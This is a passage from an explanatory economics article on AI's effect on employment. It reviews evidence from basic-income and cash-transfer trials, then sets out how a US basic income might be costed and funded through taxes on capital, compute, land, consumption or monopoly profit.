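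Such counts depend on what companies choose to say. A chief executive cutting staff because of poor sales or overhiring in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the firm more efficient. Companies that sell AI have a further reason to advertise its effect on their own payroll. Other firms may avoid mentioning AI for fear of angering staff and customers. The total could be too high or too low, and outsiders have no good way to check it. It also leaves out reduced hiring, which accounts for most of the effect in the payroll study.

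Workers' own reports suggest a much larger number. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned that summer. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Among all American workers, that would be roughly 5 million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count. But workers often do not know why their employer let them go, and sampling error could move the 3 per cent figure by about a percentage point. About 6 per cent said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9 per cent said AI had helped them get promoted.

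The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US estimate in a November 2026 report that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. They attribute the gap to firms hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

That estimate includes jobs that were never created, which layoff counts leave out, but it depends on the trend used for comparison. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so much of the gap is growth that did not happen. The years before the pandemic had low interest rates and a long expansion, and firms might have slowed their hiring afterwards even without AI. More recent figures are mixed. Professional and business services added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026, but that sector includes temporary and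 support staff as well as lawyers and consultants.

### What a low unemployment rate leaves out

The official unemployment rate leaves out most people who have not looked for a job in the past four weeks, so it can fall because people give up looking. This is roughly what happened in November, when the labour force shrank by about 178,000. If all of those people had been unemployed the month before, their departure alone would have lowered the rate from 4.1 to 4.0 per cent.

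In October, 7.1 million Americans were unemployed and another 6.0 million said they wanted a job but had not looked recently or were not available to start one. Counting both groups as unemployed would put the unemployment rate at about 7.4 per cent. Some of the 6.0 million were ill, studying or looking after children, and only 448,000 had given up because they believed there was no work for them. A further 4.8 million counted as employed but had part-time jobs and wanted full-time ones.

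The share of people over 16 who have a job or are looking for one fell from 62.5 per cent in November 2025 to 61.9 per cent in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Part of the drop may come from the new population estimates that the bureau introduces every January, since it reports little net change in the share since January 2026. The new estimates may also account for part of Rainey's figure of a million people leaving the labour force over the year. Retirement and lower immigration can also shrink the labour force, regardless of automation.

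People can also lose purchasing power without losing work. The unemployment rate treats a graduate serving coffee the same as a graduate writing software.

### Signs that the link is weakening

If machines were weakening the jobs-income link, several measures should worsen together and stay worse after the economy recovers from any slump:

| Measure | Latest US figure | Sign of a weaker link |
|---|---|---|
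| Share of people over 16 in work | 59.3% (October 2026) | A lasting fall that ageing cannot explain |
| Hourly pay after inflation | Down about 0.7% in a year (November 2026) | Years of falling pay while output per hour rises |
| Employment gap for workers aged 22–25 in exposed jobs | 19% (June 2026) | A similar gap among experienced workers |
| People who want a job but do not count as unemployed | 6.0 million (October 2026) | A steady rise while firms are expanding |
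| Pay in the next job after losing work to a machine | No regular figure | Lower pay at each move |

So far only the third row points clearly to a problem that may come from AI. Real pay has fallen, but one year of high inflation could explain that. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab now updates the comparison of young and experienced workers every month in its *Canaries Dashboard*, on the theory that trouble will show up first among the most exposed groups.

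The last row would be the most informative because it would show whether people who lose their jobs can still find work that people do better than machines. German researchers were able to follow individual factory workers from one employer to the next because social security records cover their whole careers. Similar records for people leaving office jobs exposed to automation would show whether they find equally good work.

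Good figures on all five measures would not rule out a later break, because they would come from an economy in which people still have many tasks to move into, and in models of full automation wages can rise for years before they collapse. Bad figures would not prove a lasting break either, since pay falls and then recovers in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios.

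## What cash payments do to work and well-being

If machines made wages too low to live on, the most direct remedy would be to give households cash. Critics expect people with a guaranteed income to stop working, and supporters expect them to become healthier or start businesses. Researchers have tested both expectations since 1968 by giving some people money and comparing them with similar people who got little or nothing.

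People with more money can afford more free time, so an unconditional payment should lead them to work somewhat less. Economists call this the income effect. A payment that shrinks as earnings rise gives people a second reason to work less. Suppose a negative income tax guarantees a family $12,000 a year and takes back 50 cents of every dollar it earns:

payment = $12,000 − 0.5 × earnings

If a cash benefit shrinks by 50 cents for each extra dollar a family earns, an extra $100 of wages leaves the family only $50 better off. The change in how much people work in response to this lower reward is called the substitution effect. A basic income does not shrink as earnings rise, so it has only an income effect (people may work less because they have more money), unless the taxes that fund it also reduce how much of their wages people keep. Cash could also increase work by helping someone pay for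 childcare, a car or stock for a shop.

The main studies differ in whom they paid, how much and for how long:

| Place and years | Payment | Recipients | Compared with | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1968 to early 1980s | Negative income tax, mostly for 3 or 5 years | Low-income families | Similar families outside the scheme | Yearly hours down about 5% for husbands and 21% for wives |
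| Finland, 2017–18 | €560 a month for 2 years, in place of benefits | 2,000 unemployed people | Others on the same benefits | 1.5 more days of work in the first year, within the range of chance |
| Illinois and Texas, 2020–23 | $1,000 a month for 3 years | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21–40 | 2,000 people who got $50 a month | Labour market participation down 3.9 points, and 1–2 fewer hours a week |
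| Germany, 2021–24 | €1,200 a month for 3 years | 107 adults aged 21–40 living alone | 1,580 people without the payment | No clear change in employment, and 1.3 fewer hours a week, within the range of chance |
| Rural Kenya, from 2018 | About $23 a month for 12 years or 2 years, or about $500 at once | All adults in 195 villages | 100 villages without payments | No overall change, but a shift from wage work to self-employment |
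| Alaska, since 1982 | Yearly dividend, $1,606 in 2019 | Nearly all residents | A weighted mix of other states | No change in employment, but more part-time work |
| Iran, since 2010 | Monthly payment, at first over a quarter of the median household's income | Nearly everyone | Households for which the payment mattered less | No clear fall |

### The negative income tax experiments

The first American experiment began in New Jersey in 1968, shortly before Nixon proposed his income floor. Others followed in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver. The four experiments had 8,700 participants in total, according to *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026).

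In a 1985 summary of the results, the economist Philip Robins estimated that husbands worked an average of 89 fewer hours a year, wives 117 fewer and single mothers 123 fewer, equivalent to two to three weeks of full-time work. The percentage reductions differ more, at about 5, 21 and 13 per cent, mainly because wives worked far fewer hours to begin with.

These figures may be too high. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) lists several faults in the experiments, including errors in random assignment, uneven dropout and systematic misreporting of income. Under the formula above, a family that hid $100 of earnings would receive another $50, so part of the apparent fall in work may have been underreporting.

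The finding on marriage did the most political damage. In the late 1970s the sociologists Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld reported that Black and white couples in Seattle and Denver broke up much more often if they had a guaranteed income, about 50 percent more often in some estimates. One explanation was that a wife with her own income no longer had to stay in a bad marriage. Moynihan, by then a senator, turned against a guaranteed income.

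Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker re-analysed the data in 1990. The experiment had also offered many families job counselling and training, and the original estimates had not fully separated the effects of these services from those of the money. When Cain and Wissoker looked at the payments alone, among couples with children, they found no clear effect on break-ups. The original pattern was also odd, because the most generous payments should have given wives the most independence but were associated with the smallest increases in break-ups. Hannan and Tuma defended their findings, and the two sides never agreed, but the evidence for a large effect is weak.

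Canada ran a similar experiment, called Mincome, in Manitoba in the 1970s. Researchers assigned families to the payments at random in Winnipeg, while in the small town of Dauphin any family with a low enough income could claim them. Derek Hum and Wayne Simpson later estimated that working hours fell by about 1 per cent for men, 3 per cent for married women and 5 per cent for single women.

The Canadian government closed the project before anyone had analysed most of the data. Decades later, the economist Evelyn Forget compared the health records of Dauphin's residents with those of similar people elsewhere in Manitoba. Hospital admissions in Dauphin fell 8.5 per cent relative to the comparison group, and she found no increase in family break-up. But this evidence comes from one town, so other local changes in those years could be mistaken for effects of the payments.

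### Work in recent trials

The Finnish trial mainly tested whether people would work more if working paid better. The government picked 2,000 unemployed people at random and replaced their basic unemployment benefit with €560 a month, which they kept if they found a job. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021) explain in *Removing Welfare Traps* that people who stayed unemployed were no better off than before. But someone who took a job at €2,000 a month gained about €1,150 on average after tax and lost benefits, compared with €690 under the ordinary rules.

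The payments had little effect on employment in the first year. Recipients worked 1.5 days more than the control group's average of 49 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.3 days fewer to 5.4 days more. The gain in the second year was 6.6 days, but the government had tightened the rules for unemployment benefits that January, and the change affected the two groups differently. Verho and colleagues suggest that many recipients lacked the skills employers wanted. If so, a better reward for working could do little, as with other kinds of structural unemployment.

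The OpenResearch study, a trial in Illinois and Texas that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund, tested the income effect. Participants' household income averaged about $29,900, so $1,000 a month raised it by about 40 per cent. Recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than people who got $50 a month, and the gap grew during the study. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Household income from other sources fell by about 29 cents for each dollar of payment.

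Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or looking for work. The money also did not help people find better jobs, although supporters of basic income often expect it to let workers wait for a job that suits them. The average period without work grew by 0.8 months, from 7.8, but the researchers could rule out wage gains of more than 60 cents an hour. Some evidence suggested that younger recipients spent more time in education.

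*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) used social security records and found almost no effect on employment among German recipients. It estimated a fall of 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5. The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 5, so the German effect could be as large as the American one.

Weekly working hours also fell by similar amounts in the two trials, by 1.3 in Germany and by 1 to 2 in the United States. The German figure has a standard error of 1.0, so it could be due to chance. Some German participants appear to have moved from full-time to part-time work, but that result is uncertain too. The German evidence rules out a mass exit from work, but not a moderate reduction.

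#### The American pilots

American cities and charities have run many smaller trials. Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counted 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. Thirty assigned payments at random and published results on employment. On average, the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points in these 30 pilots, but lowered it by 3.2 points in the four with at least 500 recipients.

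The small pilots are too imprecise to settle the question. If a fraction *p* of people have jobs, and *n*₁ people receive payments while *n*₂ do not, the standard error of the difference in employment is roughly

√[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

The median pilot had 151 recipients, 175 people in the control group and an employment rate of 54 per cent. This gives a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the estimated effect on employment could easily be 11 points too high or too low. Estimates across the pilots ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20. In the average pilot, 37 per cent of participants dropped out, and those who stayed may have been doing better or worse than those who left.

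The four larger pilots deserve more weight, but they also have problems. The Los Angeles pilot lost 55 per cent of its sample. The pilot in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for nine months during the pandemic and found no significant effect on work. Across the four, a 10 per cent rise in household income was associated with an average fall in employment of about 1.8 per cent. Reviews of other research usually put the fall between zero and 1.2 per cent.

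### Spending, health and happiness

Recipients in the OpenResearch trial spent most of the money as it arrived. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, estimate that recipients spent 38 to 50 cents of each dollar on services and goods that people use up quickly, and 18 to 24 cents on longer-lasting goods. Together with the 29 cents of lost income, this accounts for roughly the whole dollar. Spending on housing and food rose among the most, and recipients used almost none of the money to reduce debt.

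Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* that parents who received cash payments spent more on their children each month and reported supervising them more closely.

A paper from the same trial, quoted in The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?*, found no improvement in physical health and ruled out even very small gains. Mental health and life satisfaction improved in the first year, but by the second year recipients were doing no better than the control group on either measure.

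In Germany, the gains lasted. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations and mental health by 0.31. If answers follow a bell curve, the first gain would move an average person above about two-thirds of the control group. Recipients also slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. Eighteen months after the last payment, a combined index of mental health and well-being was still 0.36 standard deviations higher, almost the same as during the trial.

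Bohmann and colleagues think the German results differ from the American ones partly because of who controlled the money. The German recipients lived alone at the start, while the average American household had three members, so $1,000 a month came to about $333 per person. Germany also has near-universal health insurance and more generous benefits than the United States. The German recipients saved about a third of their payments, or roughly €14,400 over three years. Some probably still had savings 18 months later, which could explain part of the lasting gain.

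The German result needs repeating with more people. It relies on 107 recipients' own answers, and everyone in the control group had applied for the money and not received it. Disappointment could have lowered their scores, although Bohmann and colleagues argue that it does not explain the gap. Finland's social insurance agency also found higher life satisfaction among recipients, at 7.3 out of 10 compared with 6.8 in the control group, but fewer than a third of recipients and about a fifth of the control group answered its survey.

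Few studies follow people after the payments stop. The UBI piloters network, which supports cash payment schemes, said in a September 2026 newsletter that whether financial gains last is a "largely unanswered" question. Bartik and colleagues suspect that large temporary payments do not permanently improve the finances of young, poor households.

The newest American evidence consists of individual stories. Google helped fund pilot programs in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year, and the New York Times reporter Eli Tan followed some of the recipients. In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), he describes a mother at community college who used the money to support her toddler, and later also her mother and sister when they moved in after a death in the family. Others took their children to an amusement park for the first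 time or ordered whatever they liked at a restaurant.

Tan thinks such things mattered a great deal to these families and "don't show up anywhere in economic data". He may well be right, since a survey question about stress can easily miss them. But his account has no comparison group, so it cannot show how the payments changed work or health on average.

### Businesses in Kenya

American recipients became more interested in running a business, but the number who started one did not increase significantly. The results in Kenya were very different. The charity GiveDirectly paid every adult in 44 villages about $0.75 a day and promised to continue for 12 years. In another 80 villages it paid the same amount for two years, and in 71 others it gave each adult about $500 in two instalments.

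Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, compared the villages after almost two years, when all three groups had received about the same amount. Villages with a 12-year promise had 25 per cent more businesses outside farming than villages without payments. Profit across all businesses, not counting the family's own labour as a cost, was more than 50 per cent higher. People did fewer hours of paid farm work and slightly more in their own businesses, so total work did not change. Household consumption rose by about 5 per cent, nearly all of it food, and reports of depression fell substantially.

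The lump sums had similar or larger effects on business, while the two-year payments had noticeably smaller ones. Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model in which people find it hard to save or borrow and a business needs a large initial outlay. Suppose a market stall costs $300. A couple with a lump sum can buy it immediately, but a couple on monthly payments gets about $46 a month between them and needs 13 months to buy it if they save half. A couple in the two-year group would then have 11 months of payments left to build up the business, compared with almost 11 years for a couple in the 12-year group.

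Behaviour in the villages fits this account. People promised 12 years of payments were far more likely to join savings clubs, in which members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the pot. But lump sums improved mental health less than monthly payments did, perhaps because families had risked the money in a business and knew no more was coming.

Recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic, which overlapped with the lean season on farms (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020, *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*). Recipients still reported modestly less hunger, sickness and depression than people in villages without payments.

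Other studies in poorer countries also find little sign that cash discourages work. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, reproduces the summary of a review that combined 115 studies of 72 unconditional cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries. On average, the payments increased income, food consumption, school enrolment and how much people worked.

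### Payments to nearly everyone in Alaska and Iran

Alaska has paid a yearly dividend from its oil fund to almost every resident, including children, since 1982. The state didn't choose recipients at random, so researchers have to estimate what Alaska would have been like without the dividend. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu built a synthetic Alaska, a weighted average of other states that matched Alaska's employment and other characteristics before 1982. If the real Alaska later differs from the synthetic one, the dividend is a possible cause.

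They found no effect on employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that the dividend led some people to work less, but that spending it created enough jobs in shops and services to make up for this. But Corinth and Mayhew cite a study by Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn, based on survey data from 2005 to 2015, which found that people worked up to 1.8 per cent less for every 10 per cent of extra income. A synthetic state also cannot account for events that affected only Alaska, such as swings in its oil industry.

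Iran's payments were much larger relative to incomes. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the prices of fuel and bread and began paying almost every household a fixed monthly sum per person. At first this came to more than a quarter of the median household's income. Many Iranians believed the payments were making poor people lazy.

Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei tested whether the payments discouraged work by following the same households before and after they began. Everyone received the same sum, so it mattered much more to poor families than to rich ones. If the money discouraged work, people in poorer households should have cut back the most. They found no such pattern overall, with a possible exception among people in their twenties, some of whom may have stayed in education.

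But the same households faced higher energy prices at the same time, which gave them a reason to work more and could have hidden a small income effect. The government never abolished Iran's payment, but kept it at the same number of rials for years while prices rose several times over, so it lost most of its purchasing power.

### Why the results differ

In a poor Kenyan village, many people could earn more from their work if they had money to invest. Someone who wants to sell vegetables may lack $300 for a stall, and no bank will lend it. Cash removes that obstacle, and neighbours who also receive cash become customers. A worker in Dallas who wants a higher income usually needs a better job, and $1,000 a month does little to help them get one. In both places, extra income reduces the need to work, but in Kenya the new opportunities to work offset this income effect.

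The size of the payment matters too. Nobody can live on $1,606 a year in Alaska, so few people would leave a job because of the dividend. At the other extreme, a study of American lottery winners by Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found that earnings fell by 52 cents for every extra dollar of unearned income, compared with a 16-cent fall in recipients' own income in the OpenResearch trial. The comparison is rough because lottery players differ from the low-income adults in the trial, and a single large prize differs from a monthly payment.

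Across the American pilots, larger payments relative to income were not associated with larger falls in employment. This is weak evidence that payment size does not matter, because most of the pilots were too small to measure even the average effect well.

Payments also have less effect when they replace money people already received. The Finnish payment replaced a benefit of about the same size, so recipients who stayed out of work had nothing extra to spend.

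### When everyone gets the money

The German trial paid 107 people in a country of more than 80 million, and the US trial paid 1,000 people spread across parts of Illinois and Texas. Neither gave landlords or employers any reason to respond. If every tenant in Chicago received $1,000 a month, many would look for better flats at the same time. Unless builders added homes, rents would rise and some of the money would go to landlords.

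Cash payments could raise or lower wages. Workers with another income can refuse bad jobs, which would force employers to offer more, but they can also afford to accept lower pay for work they enjoy. Bernhard and colleagues use a model of job search to show that theory alone does not determine which effect is larger. German recipients did not ask for noticeably higher wages before taking a new job, but employers did not know about the payments, so they had no reason to change their offers.

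In the Kenyan experiment, wages and land prices rose in the villages with long-term payments. Consumer prices in nearby markets did not clearly change, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise. GiveDirectly reports a stronger result from a separate Kenyan study in which 10,500 poor households received one-time payments of $1,000 each. According to *Study* (Blair, 2025), the local economy grew by 2.5 times the amount paid out, without inflation.

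In both cases the money came from donors abroad, so the villages gained new spending without anyone there paying for it. A national basic income would mostly move money between people in the same country. Someone who earns $80,000, receives a basic income of $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in income tax is no richer. There is therefore no income effect, but a higher tax rate reduces the reward for an extra hour's work. None of the recent trials included the people who would pay for the scheme, some of whom might also work less.

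Alaska and Iran avoid part of this problem because they pay nearly everyone. But oil revenue pays for Alaska's dividend, and Iran introduced its payments together with a large change in energy prices. Neither country shows what would happen if income taxes financed a payment large enough to live on.

### A payment for life

A payment of $1,000 a month adds up to $36,000 over three years and $480,000 over 40. A recipient who knows the money will stop has good reason to keep a job, because finding another later may be difficult. Someone with a lifetime guarantee might retire at 50, train for longer or never start a career, and a three-year trial can't reliably detect any of these choices.

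Standard theory predicts that people spread a temporary gain over the rest of their lives, so a short trial produces only a small part of the response to a permanent payment. The OpenResearch participants instead used nearly all the money as it arrived. For people like them, the response to a lifetime payment might be closer to what the trial measured. But their earnings fell further behind the control group's as the study went on, so three years may have been too short to see the full effect.

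Attitudes could also change. A person who stops working during a trial still has friends, relatives and neighbours with jobs, and may feel some pressure to find a job. If many people had a guaranteed income from birth, that pressure might weaken. The Kenyan trial promises payments for 12 years, much longer than most other trials, but it takes place in farming villages where most families produce some of their own food.

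### When less work is a cost

All these studies took place in economies where most adults who wanted a job could find one. Most of the German recipients had jobs when the payments started and kept them, which Bohmann and colleagues think contributed to their well-being. A clerk whose occupation had disappeared might get less satisfaction from the same money. The Finnish recipients were unemployed, but people around them were finding jobs. No one has run a trial with people who live on cash payments because machines have taken most of the work.

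The results on work would also mean something different in such an economy. Today, when someone works an hour less, an employer loses an hour's production. The worker gives up pay but gains an hour of free time, which they presumably value at least as much. Everyone else mainly loses tax revenue, though there may also be disruption if the job is hard to fill. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that the German government lost about €94 a month per recipient in taxes and social insurance contributions, between 7 and 8 per cent of the payment. The standard error was €67, so the true loss could be anywhere from zero to more than twice the estimate.

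If there were too few jobs for everyone who wanted one, a person who left work could make room for someone who wanted the job more, and production would hardly fall. If machines could do the work cheaply, production would hardly fall even if nobody filled the vacancy. In the earlier kitchen example, where a machine holds the cook's wage down to 50 cents an hour, society loses about 50 cents' worth of meals when the cook takes an hour off. In Restrepo's model, the output of the whole economy would likewise barely fall if many people stopped working once compute was abundant.

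During a transition, both situations could exist at once. A basic income might let a former office worker stop looking for a job that no longer exists, with almost no effect on anyone else. The same payment might lead a nurse to drop one shift a week while hospitals still had no machine to cover it.

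## What a basic income would cost and what could fund it

The United States had 269.8 million residents aged 18 or over in July 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026). Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost

269.8 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion a year.

The federal government collected $5.40 trillion in the year to September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026), so the payments would take 60 per cent of its revenue. The government spent $7.40 trillion that year, including $1.36 trillion to service its debt, so it had no spare revenue to fund the payments.

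Including the country's 72 million children at the same rate would raise the cost to $4.10 trillion. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner calculate in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that $15,000 a year for each person would cost more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. Even so, $15,000 is slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone.

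### Gross and net cost

These are gross costs, which count every payment. They overstate how much money changes hands, because many people would pay for their own grant through higher taxes. In the example below, five people each receive $12,000 and pay a 30 per cent tax on their other income:

| Other income | Grant | Tax | Gain or loss | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 | $12,000 |
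| $20,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | +$6,000 | $26,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 | −$6,000 | $54,000 |
| $80,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | −$12,000 | $68,000 |
| Total: $200,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

The break-even income is the grant divided by the tax rate, or $12,000 / 0.3 = $40,000. The gross cost is $60,000, but the net cost is only $18,000, the amount that moves from one person to another.

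Net cost better measures redistribution, but gross cost still matters because the tax has to raise all of it, and a higher tax rate weakens the incentive to work. The 30 per cent pays only for the grant, so the government would need further taxes for everything else it does.

For the whole country, the required rate is lower because average income is higher. Americans' income from work and property came to about $23.7 trillion at an annual rate in January 2026. A flat tax of about 14 per cent on that income would pay for $1,000 a month per adult if nobody worked or saved less as a result. An adult with the average income, about $88,000, would pay as much in tax as they received. The actual rate would have to be higher, because the total includes income the government does not now tax, such as employers' contributions to health insurance.

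Some advocates would save money by abolishing existing benefits. Apart from Medicare and Medicaid, American transfers come to about $2.8 trillion a year, so abolishing all of them would not cover the $3.24 trillion. It would also hurt many of the people who depend on them. The average Social Security retirement pension is more than $22,500 a year, so replacing it with $12,000 would cut it nearly in half. In a review cited by Dynan and colleagues, Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein found that a UBI would give a much larger share of transfers to childless adults who are neither old nor disabled.

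### The same result from a negative income tax

An NIT with a $12,000 guarantee and a 30 per cent withdrawal rate would give these five people the same final incomes. The person with no other income would get $12,000, the person on $20,000 would get $6,000, and the person on $40,000 would get nothing. Above that, a 30 per cent tax on income over $40,000 would take $6,000 and $12,000 from the other two. Under both schemes,

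final income = $12,000 + 0.7 × other income.

With a UBI, the government collects $60,000 in tax and pays out $60,000, while with an NIT it collects and pays out only $18,000. Someone comparing the two budgets could conclude that the NIT costs less than a third as much, although nobody is better or worse off under one than the other.

An NIT costs less if it withdraws the payment faster. If it withdraws 50 cents per dollar earned, the break-even income falls to $24,000 and fewer people receive anything. But low earners also gain less from working. A UBI with a higher tax on low incomes would have the same effect.

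The schemes also differ in timing. A UBI arrives every month regardless of a person's earnings, but the office running an NIT has to know those earnings first. If it uses last year's tax return, someone who loses a job in March may wait a year for help. If it uses estimates, it will sometimes have to reclaim money that people have already spent. A UBI can be paid without knowing anyone's income, but the tax authority still has to measure everyone's income to collect the tax.

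### The shrinking wage-tax base

Most federal revenue comes from taxes on people's income, and most of that income is pay from work. In the first seven months of fiscal 2026, income and payroll taxes brought in $2.83 trillion of the $3.32 trillion the government collected, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Employers and others withheld $2.23 trillion of this before paying people.

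Automation could shrink this tax base just as more people need support. If a government raises money only from wages, then

tax rate on wages = share of national income needed / labour share.

Raising 15 per cent of national income from a tax on pay requires a 25 per cent rate when the labour share is 60 per cent, and a 75 per cent rate when it is 20 per cent. If the labour share falls below 15 per cent, even a 100 per cent tax on pay would not raise enough.

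Wage taxes would stop working before that point, because people work less when they keep less of their pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a wage tax can raise as a share of output:

maximum revenue = *s* / (1 + ε*s*)

Here *s* is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people respond to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when the labour share is 60 per cent and 18 per cent when it is 20 per cent. With the same ε, a 75 per cent tax would halve the amount of work people do.

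High taxes on pay also give employers a reason to replace people with machines. Dynan and colleagues estimate that abolishing American payroll taxes would make workers roughly 15 per cent cheaper to employ. Raising those taxes to fund a UBI would make them more expensive. If labour's share of income falls far enough, the money for a UBI has to come from something other than wages.

### What else a government could tax

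| Tax | Who or what it falls on | Ways to avoid it | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income | People who receive profits, interest and dividends | Moving profits or assets abroad, or delaying sales | Saving and investment |
| Robots | Owners of machines that fit a legal definition | Using machines outside the definition, or producing abroad | Automation, including useful automation |
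| Compute | Owners of data centres and AI chips | Building data centres in another country | Investment in AI hardware |
| Land | Landowners, according to the value of the site without its buildings | Disputing the valuation | Almost nothing |
| Consumption | Anyone who spends money, including old savings | Unrecorded sales, or doing the work at home | Buying things instead of making them, and paid work |
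| Monopoly profit | Owners of firms that earn more than they needed to attract investment | Shifting profits abroad or inflating costs | Little if officials measure it correctly, but risky investment if they do not |

#### Capital, robots and compute

The United States taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the owners of extra capital income from AI would pay an average tax of about 15 per cent on it, compared with 25.9 per cent on the top fifth's income as a whole. Lawmakers created much of this gap deliberately to encourage firms to invest. To fund a basic income of $1,000 a month by taxing only rent, interest and dividends, the government would need a tax of about 60 per cent on top of existing taxes. The rate would be lower if the tax also covered the profits that companies keep.

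Robot and compute taxes are narrower taxes on capital. Korinek and Lockwood advise against using them to raise revenue while people still account for most consumption, because these taxes push firms towards more expensive ways of producing things. They would instead use a form of consumption tax that covers what AI and robots provide to households, such as a cleaning robot's services, and exempts business use.

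Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas support a tax on automation for a different reason. They want it to stop competing firms from automating too much. In their model, a basic income can attract more competitors into the market and make excessive automation worse, so they see it as a complement to the tax rather than a substitute.

Governments could also charge for the hardware before anyone builds it. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal in which countries would cap the total number of robots and the amount of compute, auction permits to build them, and share the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Owners would find this charge harder to evade than a tax on later profits, but the cap would work only if countries cooperated and could detect unlicensed data centres.

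#### Land and energy

Nobody can move land abroad or make less of it, so a tax on its value does little harm to production, but it can't raise much. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of all income. The UBI of $1,000 a month would cost about a tenth of national income, so taking the entire return on natural resources would pay for less than half of it. That could change if land became much scarcer relative to everything else.

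Electricity is easy to tax because meters already record how much each data centre uses. The tax would also encourage firms to develop more efficient AI, which would be useful but would reduce the revenue.

#### Consumption

A tax of about 15 per cent on the $21.5 trillion a year that Americans spend on consumer goods and services would pay for $1,000 a month per adult. The tax would raise prices, so the $12,000 a year would buy about 13 per cent less than it does now. Poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so the tax alone would take a larger share from them, but the tax and an equal grant together would leave most of them better off. Someone who now spends $20,000 a year would pay about $3,000 more for the same goods and receive $12,000.

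A consumption tax can raise money from existing wealth without penalising people for saving. A 25 per cent consumption tax cuts what money can buy by a fifth, whether its owner spends it now or later. A tax on interest mainly penalises people who wait. Invested at 5 per cent, $100 grows to $265 in 20 years, but to only $181 if the interest is taxed at 40 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue as wages shrink.

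But a consumption tax raises little from people who spend only a small part of their income. If a few owners reinvested nearly everything, or AI systems controlled wealth themselves, the tax would miss much of the economy's output. Korinek and Lockwood think governments would then have to tax AI capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate is about 4 per cent of the capital each year. If the capital would otherwise grow 20 per cent a year, it would still grow about 15 per cent after the tax, and revenue would double roughly every five years. With a different but common assumption about how people value future consumption, the best rate is about 11 per cent.

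#### Monopoly profit

If one company controls the best AI, it may earn more profit than investors needed to fund it. In principle, a government could take that excess without discouraging investment, but officials can easily mistake a reward for risk for excess profit. For example, if an investor puts $100 million into each of ten AI companies, nine fail and the tenth pays back $1.2 billion, the successful company has returned twelve times the money put into it, but the investor has made only 20 per cent overall. A tax that took most of the profit on the successful company would leave the investor with an overall loss.

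*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes a surcharge on large firms' AI profits above what they earned before adopting AI, with the revenue going to workers as a tax credit. If the credit worked like the existing earned income tax credit, it would not reach people with no earnings, the people a UBI is meant to protect.

A government could also prevent the excess profit by capping the price of AI at its cost. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) finds that such a cap would increase the use of AI and leave more income to redistribute. Its model takes the technology's progress as given, so it leaves out any effect of the cap on companies' willingness to develop better AI.

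### Which tax base lasts

Growiec and colleagues compare the same taxes by asking which inputs will stay scarce. In their model, production needs physical capital and thinking. Physical capital includes robots and compute, and either people or AI can do the thinking. Machines and thinking are of little use without each other, so in the long run income goes to whichever is in short supply. They consider three scenarios:

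| Scenario | What limits output in the long run | Where income goes |
|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool that people use | Human thinking and physical capital | Workers and owners of capital |
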